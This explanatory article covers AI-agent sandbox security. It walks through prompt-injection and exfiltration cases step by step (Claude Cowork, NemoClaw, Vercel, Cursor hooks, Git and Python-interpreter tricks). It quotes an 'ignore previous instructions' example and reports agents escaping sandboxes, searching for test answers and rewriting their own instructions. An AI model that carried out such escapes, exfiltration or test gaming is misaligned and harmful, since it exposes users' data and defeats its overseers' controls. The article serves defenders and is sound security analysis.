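# Security risks that remain when AI agents run on a restricted host: vetting tools, model calls and outside requests

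## What a restricted host stops and what it leaves open

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, the surrounding software carries them out, and the model reads the results and continues. A multi-agent application combines several agents that have different tools and pass work and messages to one another. Because these programs run commands, edit files and send mail, developers often start by securing the host, the machine the agents run on. They put the agents in a sandbox, which enforces limits on the files, programs and network addresses a process can reach.

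A sandbox can work as its developer configured it and still fail to prevent harm. Data can leave through an address the developer approved, and a trusted program outside the sandbox can run a file that an agent wrote inside it. Tools can become malicious after installation, and an intermediary can alter the model's responses. One agent can mislead another, or do damage using only its legitimate permissions. These risks come mostly from what an agent does between receiving a request and answering it.

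### How an agent works

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, follows. The program first assembles a prompt from its standing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request, and sends it to the model, usually over the network. The model returns either a final answer or a tool call, a structured request with a tool name and arguments (for instance, to run a shell command in a particular folder). The program, not the model, executes the call, then appends the output to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back. One request can lead to hundreds of tool calls before the model produces a message for the user and the cycle stops.

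An ordinary operating system gives each process its own memory. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) surveyed current agents and found that tools called one after another share a single model context, and that no agent had a deliberate policy for separating them. The user's request, a web page that a tool fetched ten steps ago and the contents of a private file can therefore all end up in the same growing prompt. A container around the agent does not prevent this, because the mixing happens inside the prompt.

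Some tools are part of the agent program. Others come from separate servers through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard by which agents discover and call tools. Under the MCP specification, each tool has a name, a schema for its inputs and usually a description in ordinary language, and a server can change its list of tools while agents are using it. The calls are simple, like the sample in the project's announcement of its July version (Model Context Protocol, 2026), which contains a tool name, "search", one argument, "otters", and some details about the program making the call. Under MCP's safety principles, which the protocol cannot enforce, developers should treat every tool as arbitrary code and distrust descriptions of a tool's behavior unless they trust the server.

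In a multi-agent application, an orchestrator (itself an agent or an ordinary program) decides which agent acts next. Dividing the tools among agents helps security because the agent that reads web pages need not be able to send mail. But it also adds a risk. Jing, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety*, point out that messages between agents are channels a single agent does not have. Other agents may forward a bad message, summarize it or store it in shared memory, and a local failure can then spread through the whole system.

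### What each limit enforces

A container gives the processes inside it their own view of files, running programs and network connections. It still shares the host's kernel, the core of the operating system, so a flaw in the kernel could let code escape the container. Anthropic's guide *Securely deploying AI agents* compares this with two stronger arrangements. gVisor intercepts a container's requests to the kernel and handles most of them itself. Pure computation still runs at about full speed, but work that opens and closes many files can run 10 to 200 times slower. A virtual machine has its own kernel, so an attacker who breaks that kernel has not yet reached the host's. The isolation then depends on the hypervisor, the software that runs the virtual machine. Virtual machines used to be heavy, but Firecracker, a stripped-down one, starts in under 125 milliseconds and adds less than 5 MiB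 of memory.

File limits are more mundane. The developer mounts only the folders the task needs and makes them read-only where possible.

An egress allowlist lists the outside addresses that a sandboxed process may send traffic to. In a strict setup, the container has no network connection of its own, only a socket to a proxy, which is a relay program on the host. The proxy forwards requests to listed addresses and refuses the rest. It can also add passwords and keys to outgoing requests, so that the agent never holds them. By default, though, the proxy in the sandbox of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, relies on the host name that the sandboxed program supplies and does not inspect encrypted traffic. Anthropic therefore warns that approving a broad domain such as github.com can allow data to leak.

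File limits and network limits depend on each other. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* argues that without network limits, an agent under an attacker's control could send out the user's SSH keys, which give access to other machines, and that without file limits, it could escape the sandbox and regain network access.

A sandbox often encloses less of an agent than people expect. *Planarian* (2026) treats sandboxing as an optional feature that confines the execution of local tools; remote tools run elsewhere. Claude Code's built-in sandbox covers shell commands but not its file tools, local MCP servers or hooks (commands that run automatically at set events). Bolin explains that Codex's sandbox similarly applies to its own shell tool, and that tools from MCP servers must supply their own safeguards. A developer who wants everything behind one boundary has to run the entire agent program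 inside a container or virtual machine.

A host can be closed almost completely, but the agent can then accomplish less. When Claude runs code in the chat product claude.ai, it does so in a temporary container on Anthropic's servers, with no access to the user's own files. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes the result in terms of blast radius, the most damage an agent could do if it failed or an attacker took it over. Very little can go wrong there, but Claude also has no workspace that lasts from one session to the next. An agent that repairs a company's code has to write to that code, and one that answers mail has to reach a mail server. Nearly all agents have to reach a model on someone else's computers. Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* states that prompts and the files Claude reads go to the model provider with or without a sandbox.

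### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

Prompt injection is text from an untrusted source that the model follows as if it were an instruction. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a line in his CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve him for interview, and the model may do so.

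David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, doubts that anyone will ever fix prompt injection completely. Developers can prevent SQL injection, a similar flaw in databases, by using queries that keep commands and data separate. A language model has no such separation, because it predicts each token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far.

A confused deputy is a program that is tricked into using its legitimate authority on behalf of someone who lacks that authority. The name comes from an incident that Norm Hardy recounts in *The Confused Deputy* (1988). At Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time, the compiler had permission to write in its own directory so that it could keep usage statistics there. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which happened to be in the same directory.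 The user had no right to overwrite that file, but the operating system checked only the compiler's rights, so the debugging output replaced the billing data.

Hardy concluded that the compiler drew authority from two sources and had no way to keep them apart. An agent has the same problem in a worse form, because the compiler at least received its file name in a fixed slot, while an agent works with the user's authority on text that may come from anyone. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies and advises estimating the harm that prompt injection could do by imagining that the attacker has direct control of the agent's tools.

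Anthropic sorts the risks by source into user misuse, model misbehavior and external attacks. User misuse includes both malice and carelessness, such as running a destructive command without understanding it. Model misbehavior is a harmful action that nobody asked for. Anthropic has seen Claude models escape a sandbox to finish a task, and search a project's history for the answers to a coding test. External attackers work through tools, files or the network, using prompt injection or conventional attacks on the software around the model. A limit on the host applies equally to all three, and much of its appeal is that nobody has to guess the motive first.

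### An office assistant with six openings

In a hypothetical but ordinary application, a company gives an employee an office assistant made of four agents: an orchestrator, a web reader, a coder and a mail agent. All four run in one container on the employee's laptop, which is more careful than the common shortcut of isolating only shell commands. The container can read and write only one project folder. Its egress allowlist permits connections only to a model API (the address where the model receives requests), a package registry that supplies software libraries, a code host and a mail service.

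The employee asks the assistant to compare a supplier's new prices with last quarter's orders and mail the result to Dana in purchasing. The orchestrator hands the first step to the web reader. The container has no general access to the web, so the web reader uses a search tool that the model provider runs on its own servers, and the text of the supplier's page comes back through the model API. The allowlist restricts only where the container can connect, so it doesn't keep this outside text from coming in. The web reader sends a summary to the orchestrator, which passes the prices to the coder. The coder fetches the order records from the code host, installs a spreadsheet library from the registry, writes a script, runs it and saves a table in the project folder. The mail agent then sends the table to Dana using the mail service's MCP tool.

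Nothing went wrong there. But harm could have entered or left at six places, with every host limit in force.

1. Approved addresses. The code host serves millions of accounts, and the proxy checks only that a request goes to the code host. If the supplier's page carried hidden instructions and the coder followed them, it could send the order records to an attacker's account at the same address. Files left Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for office work, in much this way, through Anthropic's own API.

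2. Files that outside programs read later. The laptop and the container share the project folder. The employee's code editor will open it tomorrow, with the employee's full rights, and some files in such a folder are settings that make other programs run commands. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* accordingly recommends that agents never be able to write to configuration files, even inside their own workspace.

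3. Tools. A developer can read the code of a locally installed tool and fix its version. The mail tool runs on someone else's server, and as Anthropic notes of remote tools in general, its behavior can change at any time after approval. Its operator could also practise tool poisoning, which means placing hostile instructions in the tool's description, where the model reads them and the user usually does not. Even an honest mail tool will deliver whatever strangers have written to the employee.

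4. Model responses. Each command that the coder runs starts as text in a response from the model API. Suppose the company reaches its models through an LLM router, a service between an agent and model providers that forwards requests and can read and change them. The router's operator could swap one command for another, and the agent program would run the replacement like any other. This opening is easy to overlook. Jing and colleagues organize agent safety around five boundaries (user and agent, agent and tool, agent and execution, agent and agent, system and environment), and none of them separates the agent program from its model.

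5. Messages between agents. The web reader hands its summary to the orchestrator inside the container, so no network rule applies to the handover. The summary does go out to the model API as part of the orchestrator's next prompt, but the allowlist permits that address and the proxy does not judge the text. If hidden text from the supplier's page survives into the summary, it reaches the orchestrator as a report from a colleague. Anthropic sees both sides of this. A subordinate agent can shield the main one by returning structured facts in place of raw text, but an application that trusts the subordinate's output more than it would trust the raw page has given attackers a new way in.

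6. Permitted actions. The coder may delete anything in the project folder, and the mail agent may write to anyone. A misunderstanding is enough: the mail agent sends the price comparison to the supplier, say, and the mail service accepts it because the employee's account has every right to send mail.

### What the limits achieve

Even if the hidden text takes over the coder completely, the container limits what the attacker can do. The coder still cannot read the employee's other folders, connect to a server of the attacker's choosing, or plant a program in the laptop's startup files. NVIDIA's security testers list network limits and blocks on writing outside the workspace among their mandatory controls because these stop simple attacks they have seen in practice, such as giving an outsider remote control of the machine. The attacker can still use the six openings, but each gives less access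 than an unrestricted laptop would.

In February 2026, during an internal exercise at Anthropic, a researcher persuaded an employee by email to paste a prompt into Claude Code. The prompt looked like routine setup work, but one step was to collect the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude did this in 24 of 25 runs. Defenses in the model had little to detect because the instructions came from the user. File limits that kept the credentials out of reach, or an egress limit that blocked the outside address, would have stopped the theft regardless of how the model judged the request.

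Training makes models harder to trick. Anthropic reported in May 2026 that single attempts on a prompt-injection benchmark succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7 about 0.1% of the time. With 100 attempts, each adapted to the earlier ones, attackers succeeded 5 or 6% of the time. These rates are impressively low, but training doesn't guarantee that an attack will fail, especially when the attacker can keep trying.

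The firmest guarantee is that a credential that never enters the sandbox cannot be stolen from inside it, whatever causes the attempt. Anthropic applies this to the web version of Claude Code. A proxy outside the sandbox holds the real access token for the code host, and the agent gets a substitute that works only with that proxy. When the agent pushes code, the proxy attaches the real token only after checking the substitute and the contents of the request, including whether the push goes to the one branch configured for the session. An attacker in control of the agent could still push bad code to that branch, but could not steal the real token and use it on other branches.

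## Data sent out through approved addresses: Claude Cowork and NVIDIA NemoClaw

An egress allowlist usually doesn't control what a program does at an approved address, or whose account receives the data. Anthropic learned this from Claude Cowork, which runs code in a virtual machine on the user's computer. The virtual machine can open a folder the user has chosen and can connect to a limited set of outside addresses, including api.anthropic.com, which Cowork can't work without.

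### How files left Claude Cowork

PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* demonstrated the leak in January 2026, two days after Cowork's release. In the demonstration, a user connects Cowork to a folder of confidential property files, then uploads a document found online. The document poses as a skill, an installable package of instructions that teaches an agent a task, and contains text hidden from the user. When the user asks Cowork to analyze the files with the skill, the leak follows in four steps.

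1. Claude reads the document, hidden text included, and follows the hidden text as if it were an instruction.
2. The text tells Claude to upload the largest file it can find to Anthropic's Files API, a service that stores documents for use with Claude. It also supplies a key for the upload, and the key belongs to the attacker's account.
3. The egress proxy compares the destination with its list, finds api.anthropic.com there and forwards the request.
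4. Anthropic's servers receive a valid request with a valid key and store the file in the attacker's account, where the attacker can ask Claude questions about it.

The stolen file was a loan estimate with financial figures and partial Social Security numbers. Cowork never asked the user to approve anything. PromptArmor ran this demonstration on Claude Haiku, but in a second test the more resistant Opus 4.5 uploaded customer records by the same route.

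In its May 2026 account, Anthropic credits the finding to an unnamed third party. Willison (2026), a software developer, recognized the route as the one he had described in his January post about PromptArmor.

Johann Rehberger reported the vulnerability in claude.ai on 25 October 2025, before Cowork's release. According to Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate*, Anthropic closed the report an hour later as out of scope, saying it concerned model safety. Five days later, it reversed that decision and attributed the closure to a process error. Rehberger suggested that the sandbox should let Claude communicate only with the logged-in user's own account. The vulnerability was still present when Cowork came out in January 2026. Apostol (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection* that Anthropic was deploying changes to Cowork's virtual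 machine by 16 January.

Anthropic describes a fix close to the one Rehberger suggested. A proxy inside the virtual machine intercepts traffic to Anthropic's API and passes only requests that carry the session token issued to that machine, which blocks requests that use an attacker's key. The proxy also blocks request headers that would make Anthropic's servers fetch content on the sender's behalf. Anthropic could not put the check on its own servers because a request can be identified as coming from Cowork only inside the virtual machine. On the servers, it looks like a request from any other customer.

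However, an attacker who gained full control of the virtual machine might be able to tamper with a proxy running inside it. Vercel, a cloud company that sells sandboxes for agents, runs its firewall on the host so that code in the sandbox cannot change or disable it (Tuttle, 2026, *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox*).

### Every function at the address

Anthropic now suggests treating each allowlist entry as a "capability grant", because whoever controls the agent can use every function reachable at that address. It had previously thought of the allowlist as a filter on destinations. When Anthropic approved api.anthropic.com so that Cowork could call a model, it also allowed file uploads to any Anthropic account.

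Before approving an address, a developer should therefore ask whether a stranger could open an account there and receive data. This matters more than whether the company behind the address is trustworthy. By this test, code hosts, chat services and cloud storage providers are all risky to approve, even if they are well run.

Real lists are also long. *Permission Denied* (2026) tests coding agents in hardened environments, and its strict policy still admits 205 domains. The list is adapted from the default for Claude Code on the web. Checking every function at 205 domains would take a developer a long time, and the functions change.

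### The phishing exercise

In Anthropic's phishing exercise of February 2026, the hostile instructions came from the user, who had pasted in a prompt from a friendly email, rather than from a document as in Cowork. The theft succeeded in 24 of 25 runs, but every run used the same prompt, so the result measures how reliably that prompt worked, not how often Claude falls for phishing. Anthropic thinks a human contractor given the same script would have done the same.

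An egress limit would have been enough here only because the credentials went to an address that no sensible allowlist would include. If the attacker had copied the Cowork method and named an approved service where anyone can open an account, an ordinary allowlist would have let the credentials through. Only a file limit that kept Claude from reading them would then have helped.

After the exercise, staff shared the working prompt in Anthropic's internal Slack, and somebody pointed out that some of the company's agents read Slack. Text that is harmless to the people discussing it can still be an attack on an agent that reads the discussion. Staff therefore added a canary string to the thread, a distinctive piece of text that would show whether any agent had picked up the prompt.

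### Two demonstrations against NemoClaw

OpenClaw is an agent program that runs continuously as a personal assistant. NVIDIA's NemoClaw is a package for running it more safely, inside a sandbox called OpenShell. OpenShell's network rules are more specific than a plain list of addresses, because each rule also lists the programs that may use the address. By default, Git, the standard tool for managing code, can reach GitHub, but a general-purpose download program can't unless the user adds it to the rule.

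*Thinking Outside The Box* (Pearl, 2026) describes two attacks on this setup that Lasso Security demonstrated in April 2026. In both, the user asks OpenClaw for a program that tracks cryptocurrency prices, and OpenClaw installs code that the attacker wrote. Installing a software package can automatically run a bundled script. Once the script runs, the attacker no longer has to persuade the model to act, because ordinary code carries out the attack.

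In one demonstration, a script from a GitHub project read OpenClaw's configuration file, which held credentials and API keys in plain text. The script then used GitHub's own approved programs to post the contents to the attacker's project as a proposed code change. As in Cowork, the attacker supplied the credential for the upload. A first attempt had failed because GitHub detected and revoked the attacker's access token, and OpenClaw refused to run the script. Pearl then disguised the token. OpenClaw still identified the script as malicious, but only after it had run and sent out the keys.

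The other demonstration used a package from npm, the public registry for JavaScript software. Its script scheduled itself to run at regular intervals so that it would keep running after the package was removed. It then tested which approved programs could reach which approved addresses, and found that Node, the program that runs JavaScript, could reach the chat service Discord. The script sent recent command history to a Discord server that Pearl controlled, and could have sent keys just as easily. This time OpenClaw raised no alarm.

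Restricting each address to certain programs did not help much in either case. The rule that only GitHub's programs may contact GitHub stops a script from connecting directly, but the script can start one of those programs and connect through it. Blocking only Discord or only GitHub would not have been enough either, because, as Pearl notes, an attacker who lost one could switch to the other.

### Changes that last into the next session

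The script from npm also added an instruction to SOUL.md, a file that tells OpenClaw how to behave. TechTalks' *Why sandboxing OpenClaw doesn’t stop data exfiltration* explains that OpenClaw refers to this file at the start of every session, so the instruction keeps working after the original task ends. The instruction might tell the agent to prefer the attacker's packages in future, or to reassure the user that the sandbox is secure. Pearl found that the agent's memories, skills, hooks and logs could be changed in the same way.

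A network limit does not stop an injection from persisting between sessions, since nothing needs to leave the sandbox. Anthropic counts this among the growing risks because agents retain more and more: stored memories, standing instruction files, shared workspaces and the records of scheduled jobs. The agent reloads an injection in any of these each time it starts. *Caging the Agents* (2026), a paper on agents in healthcare, reports that in earlier tests of OpenClaw by Shapira and colleagues, agents turned requests made in conversation into permanent background processes and modified their own operating instructions.

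The obvious countermeasure is to make the instruction file read-only, or to allow changes only through a separate program that the agent cannot use. Pearl told TechTalks that this would make OpenClaw safer but clumsier, since many users want their assistant to remember when they tell it to change its behavior. This should be less of a drawback in a multi-agent application whose agents have fixed jobs, because an agent that reads web pages, for example, has little reason to rewrite its own instructions. Anthropic expects more developers to run classifiers over saved material when a session starts, which leaves the files writable but depends on the classifier recognizing the injection.

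### Whether NemoClaw failed

Lasso reported both attacks to NVIDIA before publishing them. NVIDIA replied that the attacks were outside the scope of its vulnerability program, and that NemoClaw uses OpenShell to limit the impact of prompt injection. Pearl answers that NemoClaw did not limit the impact of these attacks. In Pearl's view, credential theft and tampering are possible even when a user allows only the GitHub access needed for daily work.

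The test setup matters to this dispute. NemoClaw was an early alpha version, and Pearl changed four things by hand:

- added OpenAI's API to the allowlist, so that OpenClaw could use Lasso's own OpenAI key
- let Node use the rule for Discord
- let Node reach the npm registry
- installed gh, GitHub's command-line program, which the default rules permitted but the sandbox did not include

Pearl treats these as gaps in the alpha version rather than as part of the attack, and NVIDIA had already closed three of them in later versions. Pearl's view is a little generous, because the GitHub leak used gh and the Discord leak used the access that Pearl had given to Node, so neither demonstration ran on NemoClaw exactly as NVIDIA shipped it.

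The OpenAI change may matter too, because connecting to OpenAI directly put a key inside the sandbox. OpenShell already had a route to model providers that was meant to prevent this by keeping the key in a proxy outside the sandbox. However, OpenClaw's own credentials were also in the configuration file.

Still, anyone who wanted Discord or npm to work would have made much the same changes. NVIDIA's *Which Open-Source Stack Adds Policy-Based Security Guardrails to an OpenClaw Assistant?*, revised five days after Pearl's report, lists GitHub, npm and the messaging service Telegram among the addresses that NemoClaw allowed by default.

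NVIDIA had also warned of this risk. Its *OpenShell Security Best Practices*, online by 10 April, about two weeks before Pearl's report, calls each allowed endpoint "a potential data exfiltration path". But users could easily have thought they were safer than they were. According to the same guide, OpenShell could check individual web requests against rules, but by default it logged violations and forwarded the traffic anyway, unless users turned on blocking themselves.

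Pearl's claim that the sandbox didn't limit the impact goes too far. Pearl told TechTalks that without a sandbox the attacker could have reached the host's files and network, which on a developer's machine usually means SSH keys, cloud credentials and browser cookies. OpenShell prevented that, though it did not protect what was inside the sandbox with the agent.

Nobody broke NVIDIA's sandbox, as the company says, but Lasso is right that users can lose their keys even when the sandbox works. Calling the problem "out of scope" is an inadequate response. Anthropic gave Rehberger the same answer about a leak in its own product and withdrew it within a week.

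Lasso sells security for AI agents, which should affect how much weight its conclusions get. The demonstrations are easy to believe because each step uses a documented feature. But Pearl also concludes that static allowlists cannot be sufficient and that agents need checks on their intent, which favours the sort of product Lasso sells.

Pearl outlined such a check to TechTalks. One component tracks which sensitive files the agent has read and blocks data derived from a credential file if it is going to an unfamiliar server. When that test is inconclusive, a small model assesses whether the outgoing data fits the user's request. The check runs only when data is about to leave, so it would not slow most of the agent's work.

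The design is sensible and would probably have had a good chance of stopping the Cowork leak, where the user asked for an analysis but Claude uploaded data. The phishing exercise would have been harder to stop because the user's own prompt asked for the credentials to be sent out. The small model might well have classified the data as matching the request, and stopping the leak would then have depended entirely on the file tracking. Pearl gives no error rates, which matter because a coding agent often sends data to GitHub for legitimate reasons.

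### Vercel Sandbox: a flaw in the filter

The network filters in Cowork and NemoClaw enforced their rules correctly, but a flaw in Vercel Sandbox, a hosted service for running code in isolation, let data reach an unapproved server. The security startup AIR found the flaw, and Smalley (2026) reported it in October 2026 in *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape*. AIR's researchers designed a digital certificate, a file that normally proves identity, and sent it from the sandbox to an approved server. The certificate made that server send a request to a second server that the researchers controlled, and the request carried information out.

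Vercel's filter could not detect this. At the start of an encrypted connection, a program sends the name of the host it is connecting to. Vercel's *Sandbox firewall* explains that the firewall checks this name and, for an ordinary approved domain, forwards the connection without decrypting it. Vercel had already documented one weakness of this method. When several websites share servers, a program can send an approved name and then request a different site, and some servers will return it.

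A careful developer could have found the Cowork hole by noticing the upload function in the documentation of Anthropic's API, but no one could have found AIR's second server by studying the allowlist. In both cases, though, an approved server carried the data. Nic Adams, the head of another security company, described such a server to Smalley as an "unwitting courier".

According to AIR, Vercel said it needed time because it was not yet clear how to patch the flaw. Vercel did not immediately respond to Smalley's request for comment. AIR had found no sign that anyone had exploited the flaw, but could not rule it out. It believes the flaw is old. If so, the flaw was probably there during the two weeks in August when Vercel offered hackers up to $50,000 for each way through the sandbox or its firewall (Firerun, *Vercel Puts $1M on the Line to Prove Its Sandbox Holds*, 2026).

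Network filters fail in other ways too. Tuttle, writing for Vercel two months before AIR's finding, mentions empty allowlists that permit everything and host names that two components interpret differently. *Tracekit Box* (Ghosh, 2026) cites a case that OpenAI reported in September 2026, in which a research agent got out of a training sandbox without an attacker's involvement. The agent reached an outside chatbot through DNS, the system that translates host names into network addresses. OpenAI's network filter did not cover that path.

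Customers can fix a broken filter by installing the vendor's repaired version, but a filter that works correctly with overly broad rules will keep permitting too much until someone changes those rules.

### Binding requests to an account

Anthropic's fix for Cowork checks whose account a request uses as well as where the request is going. This addresses the leak directly, but the proxy has to decrypt the traffic, and each service needs its own rule because services identify their customers in different ways. Anthropic says that its hypervisors and other standard parts held up while its custom proxy failed, yet the fix is another custom proxy. It also protects only Anthropic's API, and Rehberger suspected that other addresses on Claude's default list would allow similar leaks.

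Many sandboxes have a proxy that attaches the user's key to outgoing requests, but this may not tie every request to the user's account. Vercel's firewall lets a developer attach the key only to requests with certain paths or methods. According to Vercel, other requests to the approved domain still go through unchanged. A request carrying an attacker's own key could therefore get through. To prevent this, the developer can have the firewall overwrite the key on every request to the domain, or add a final rule that rejects requests the earlier rules did not cover.

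NVIDIA's current guide, *NemoClaw Security Posture and Control Trade-Offs*, warns that a user who adds a model provider's address to the network rules bypasses the managed route. The agent could then use "a stolen or hardcoded key" with that provider.

### Limiting methods and paths

A proxy that decrypts requests can also restrict what they do. NVIDIA now lets agents download from the Python package registry but not publish to it, and advises read-only rules wherever an agent only needs to read. *Avalon-M1* (2026), a report on training agents by reinforcement learning, describes a system that checks each request against an ordered list of rules on host, path and method, and refuses any request no rule covers.

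How well path rules work depends on the service. GitHub paths normally include the account and project, so a rule can allow the company's own projects and block an attacker's. Anthropic's Files API identifies the account by the API key instead, so a path rule could block all uploads but could not block only those going to an attacker's account.

The main drawback is the work of writing rules. *Avalon-M1* found that a policy has to fit the task as well as the host, because its agents were supposed to repair software and a package registry may offer the repaired version for download. NVIDIA's optional rule set for npm does not inspect requests at all, because inspection caused compatibility problems with a recent version of Node. An agent whose job includes posting to a service also needs permission to post, and rules on HTTP methods cannot distinguish a useful message from one that contains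 stolen data.

### Private package mirrors

Both attacks on NemoClaw began with the installation of hostile code. A company can reduce that risk by hosting vetted packages on its own server and blocking access to public registries. *NVIDIA NemoClaw Research Highlights AI Sandbox Exfiltration Risks* (Underhill, 2026) recommends vetted internal repositories in response to Lasso's findings. The training sandboxes in *Arctic-SWE* (2026) can connect only to the training system and to a package proxy that requires authentication.

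Such a mirror might have kept out Pearl's npm package if someone had vetted new packages before adding them. It would not have kept out the GitHub project, because the hostile script was part of the project itself. Someone also has to maintain the mirror, and agents will sometimes need a library that isn't there.

Ghosh points out that a package mirror can also leak workspace data if it works as a proxy that fetches packages on request. The proxy can also have security flaws of its own. Firerun, drawing on Hugging Face's investigation, recounts that in July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped a sandbox by chaining eight or nine previously unknown flaws in a self-hosted package server.

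Another approach is to limit when the agent has access. Tuttle suggests installing software during a trusted setup phase and removing access to the registry before any generated code runs. *Avalon-M1* does something similar and closes every connection left over from setup when it switches to the agent's rules. This has almost no drawback when the developer knows in advance what the task requires, but an agent that needs another library partway through has to stop and ask.

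### Keeping secrets out of the sandbox

The first attack on NemoClaw was worth carrying out because the sandbox contained keys. *CapSeal* (Jin, Guo and Cheung, 2026) attributes the problem to the agent holding the key, which lets it both use the key and reveal it. The paper proposes instead giving the agent permission for a narrow action and having a trusted program use the key to carry it out. Ghosh's system gives the agent a placeholder, much as the web version of Claude Code does. It inserts the real key in only one specified part of the request, and only for the exact hosts that the developer has tied to that key.

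The proxy becomes a valuable target, and its record of approved destinations has to be right. SC Media's *Docker sandboxes vulnerability exposes developer API keys* (2026) describes a flaw in Docker Sandboxes, which attached keys from outside the sandbox to requests from add-on packages called kits. When a developer approved a kit, Docker recorded the domains it could use but did not check them again on later runs. A malicious update could redirect the requests to an attacker's server, and Docker would send the real key with them. The flaw affected keys for 13 services, including OpenAI, GitHub and Anthropic, until Docker fixed it on 30 November 2026. The logs did not show that Docker had added a key.

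The method doesn't work for some connections. For example, Vercel's firewall cannot add credentials to Postgres database connections. An attacker who takes over an agent can also still make the proxy use the key for anything the rules allow until the session ends.

Keeping keys outside the sandbox also fails to protect the other files an agent works on. The loan estimate that left Cowork wasn't a credential, and it had to be in the sandbox because the user wanted Claude to read it. The most a user can do in that case is share a smaller folder.

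## Files written inside the sandbox and run outside it: Pillar Security's seven findings

An agent can harm the host by leaving a file that a program outside the sandbox will later run, even if the agent sends no data out. Most of the seven findings that Pillar Security published in July 2026 work this way. Pillar sells security products for AI agents, including one aimed at this problem.

*The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026) introduces the series, which covers four coding products. Cursor is a code editor with a built-in agent, and Codex CLI is the terminal version of OpenAI's Codex. Google makes Gemini CLI, which also runs in a terminal, and Antigravity, an editor based on Microsoft's VS Code. All seven demonstrations were on Macs.

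An agent confined to the project folder can still affect the rest of the machine through the files it writes, though developers often assume it can't. Cohen and colleagues divide the boundary into three layers: what the agent can run, what it can write, and what programs outside the sandbox later do with those files. A sandbox can limit the first two, but it doesn't control the editor, the editor's extensions or Git. These programs take many of their instructions from files in the project folder, such as which tests to run and what to start when the folder opens. People used to write these files and their colleagues reviewed them, but now an agent can write them minutes after reading an untrusted web page.

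### A hook in Cursor, step by step

*The hook was already in the workspace* (Cohen, 2026) gives the clearest example. Claude Code keeps its hooks, the commands it runs at set events, in a settings file. For compatibility, Cursor also accepted hooks in Claude Code's format from the project folder. The attack on Cursor 2.4.37 had four steps.

1. The agent reads hostile instructions. Cohen typed them in directly, but they could equally be in a project's README, the introductory file that an agent usually reads early on. The only protection at this point is the model's own judgment.
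2. The agent writes a short script and a settings file. The settings file contains a hook that starts the script when the agent's turn ends. The sandbox checks where the files are going, and because both are inside the project, it allows them.
3. The agent finishes its turn. Cursor's approval check covers commands that the agent asks to run, and the agent never asks to run the script, so the user sees no prompt for it.
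4. Cursor's hook engine, which is outside the sandbox, finds the hook and runs the script with the user's rights. The sandbox's limits don't apply, because the script isn't running as part of the agent.

The script in the demonstration only opened the Mac's Calculator, but an attacker's script could have stolen files or installed something permanent. Each check worked as designed, but none covered the moment when a project file became a command on the host.

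Cohen blames the compatibility feature. Developers tend to protect their own product's settings but treat support for another product's format as harmless. Cursor's advisory rated the flaw 8.5 out of 10 for severity, and version 3.0.0 fixed it. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-48124 Detail*, the US government's record of the flaw, a malicious project could also have supplied the hook itself. In that case, the attacker would not have needed to influence the agent.

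### The seven findings and the four failures behind them

| Product | Route | Vendor response |
|---|---|---|
| Antigravity | Operating-system features missing from a deny list | Google accepted the report but downgraded it; no fix listed |
| Codex CLI, Cursor, Gemini CLI | Docker's privileged background service | Cursor fixed it; OpenAI paid for the report but called it informational; the Gemini CLI team said it was not a bug |
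| Cursor | A replaced Python interpreter | Fixed in 3.1.2 |
| Cursor | Git settings stored under another name | Fixed in 3.0.0 |
| Codex CLI | A "safe" Git command that could write files | Fixed in 0.95.0; OpenAI paid a bounty |
| Cursor | A hook in the project's settings | Fixed in 3.0.0 |
| Antigravity | A project setting that the editor acts on later | Google accepted the report but downgraded it; no fix listed |

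The series presents all seven findings as one pattern, but only four fit it exactly. In three of the Cursor findings and the last Antigravity one, the agent writes a permitted file, and a trusted program later runs it. In the Codex finding, the write itself happened outside the sandbox. In the Docker finding and the first Antigravity one, the agent got a service outside the sandbox to do the work immediately. Cohen and colleagues also sort the findings into four categories by what went wrong, which is more useful for choosing a defense.

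**Deny lists that miss operating-system features.** Antigravity's sandbox uses Seatbelt, Apple's mechanism for restricting what a process may ask the operating system to do. A developer can forbid everything and then allow what the agent needs, or allow everything and then forbid what looks dangerous. Lisichkin (2026), in *Escaping Antigravity's Allow-Default Seatbelt*, found that Google had allowed everything by default and had not forbidden a feature that helped the agent start a program outside the sandbox. Google's choice of design is understandable, because developers using the stricter one can spend a week tracing unexplained hangs to a service they forgot to allow.

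The attack worked only if Antigravity's Secure Mode, which is on by default, was off and the user had let commands run without approval. Lisichkin observes that the most exposed users were those who had turned on the sandbox so they could stop worrying about approvals.

The Cursor hook and the second Antigravity finding both involve project settings that act as code. *A time bomb in .vscode* (Lisichkin, 2026) explains that Antigravity blocked the agent from writing to several sensitive settings files but overlooked one that can make the editor run a command. Once the user restarts the editor and reopens the project, the editor runs the command on the host, outside Secure Mode.

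A file can be dangerous in this way without looking like a setting. Cursor comes with a Python extension that runs outside the sandbox. It searches the project for Python interpreters, the programs that run Python code, and starts each one to check its version. In *The sandbox let me edit a venv, and something else ran it*, Lisichkin (2026) had the agent replace an interpreter with a script, which the extension then ran. The extension recognizes a Python environment by the files in it, so blocking the usual folder names would not have helped. Lisichkin got the same result from folders called data_cache and build_output. Cursor fixed the flaw in version 3.1.2, according to NVD's *CVE-2026-73217 Detail*.

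Cursor's protection for Git had a similar weakness. A project's Git settings can name helper programs for Git to start, so Cursor stopped the agent from writing to the file where those settings normally are. But the rule protected only that file name, and Git identifies a repository by its contents, so the settings can be somewhere else. In *Git directories do not have to be called .git*, Cohen (2026) put them in another location. Cursor's own Git extension noticed the new repository and checked its status, which started the attacker's helper.

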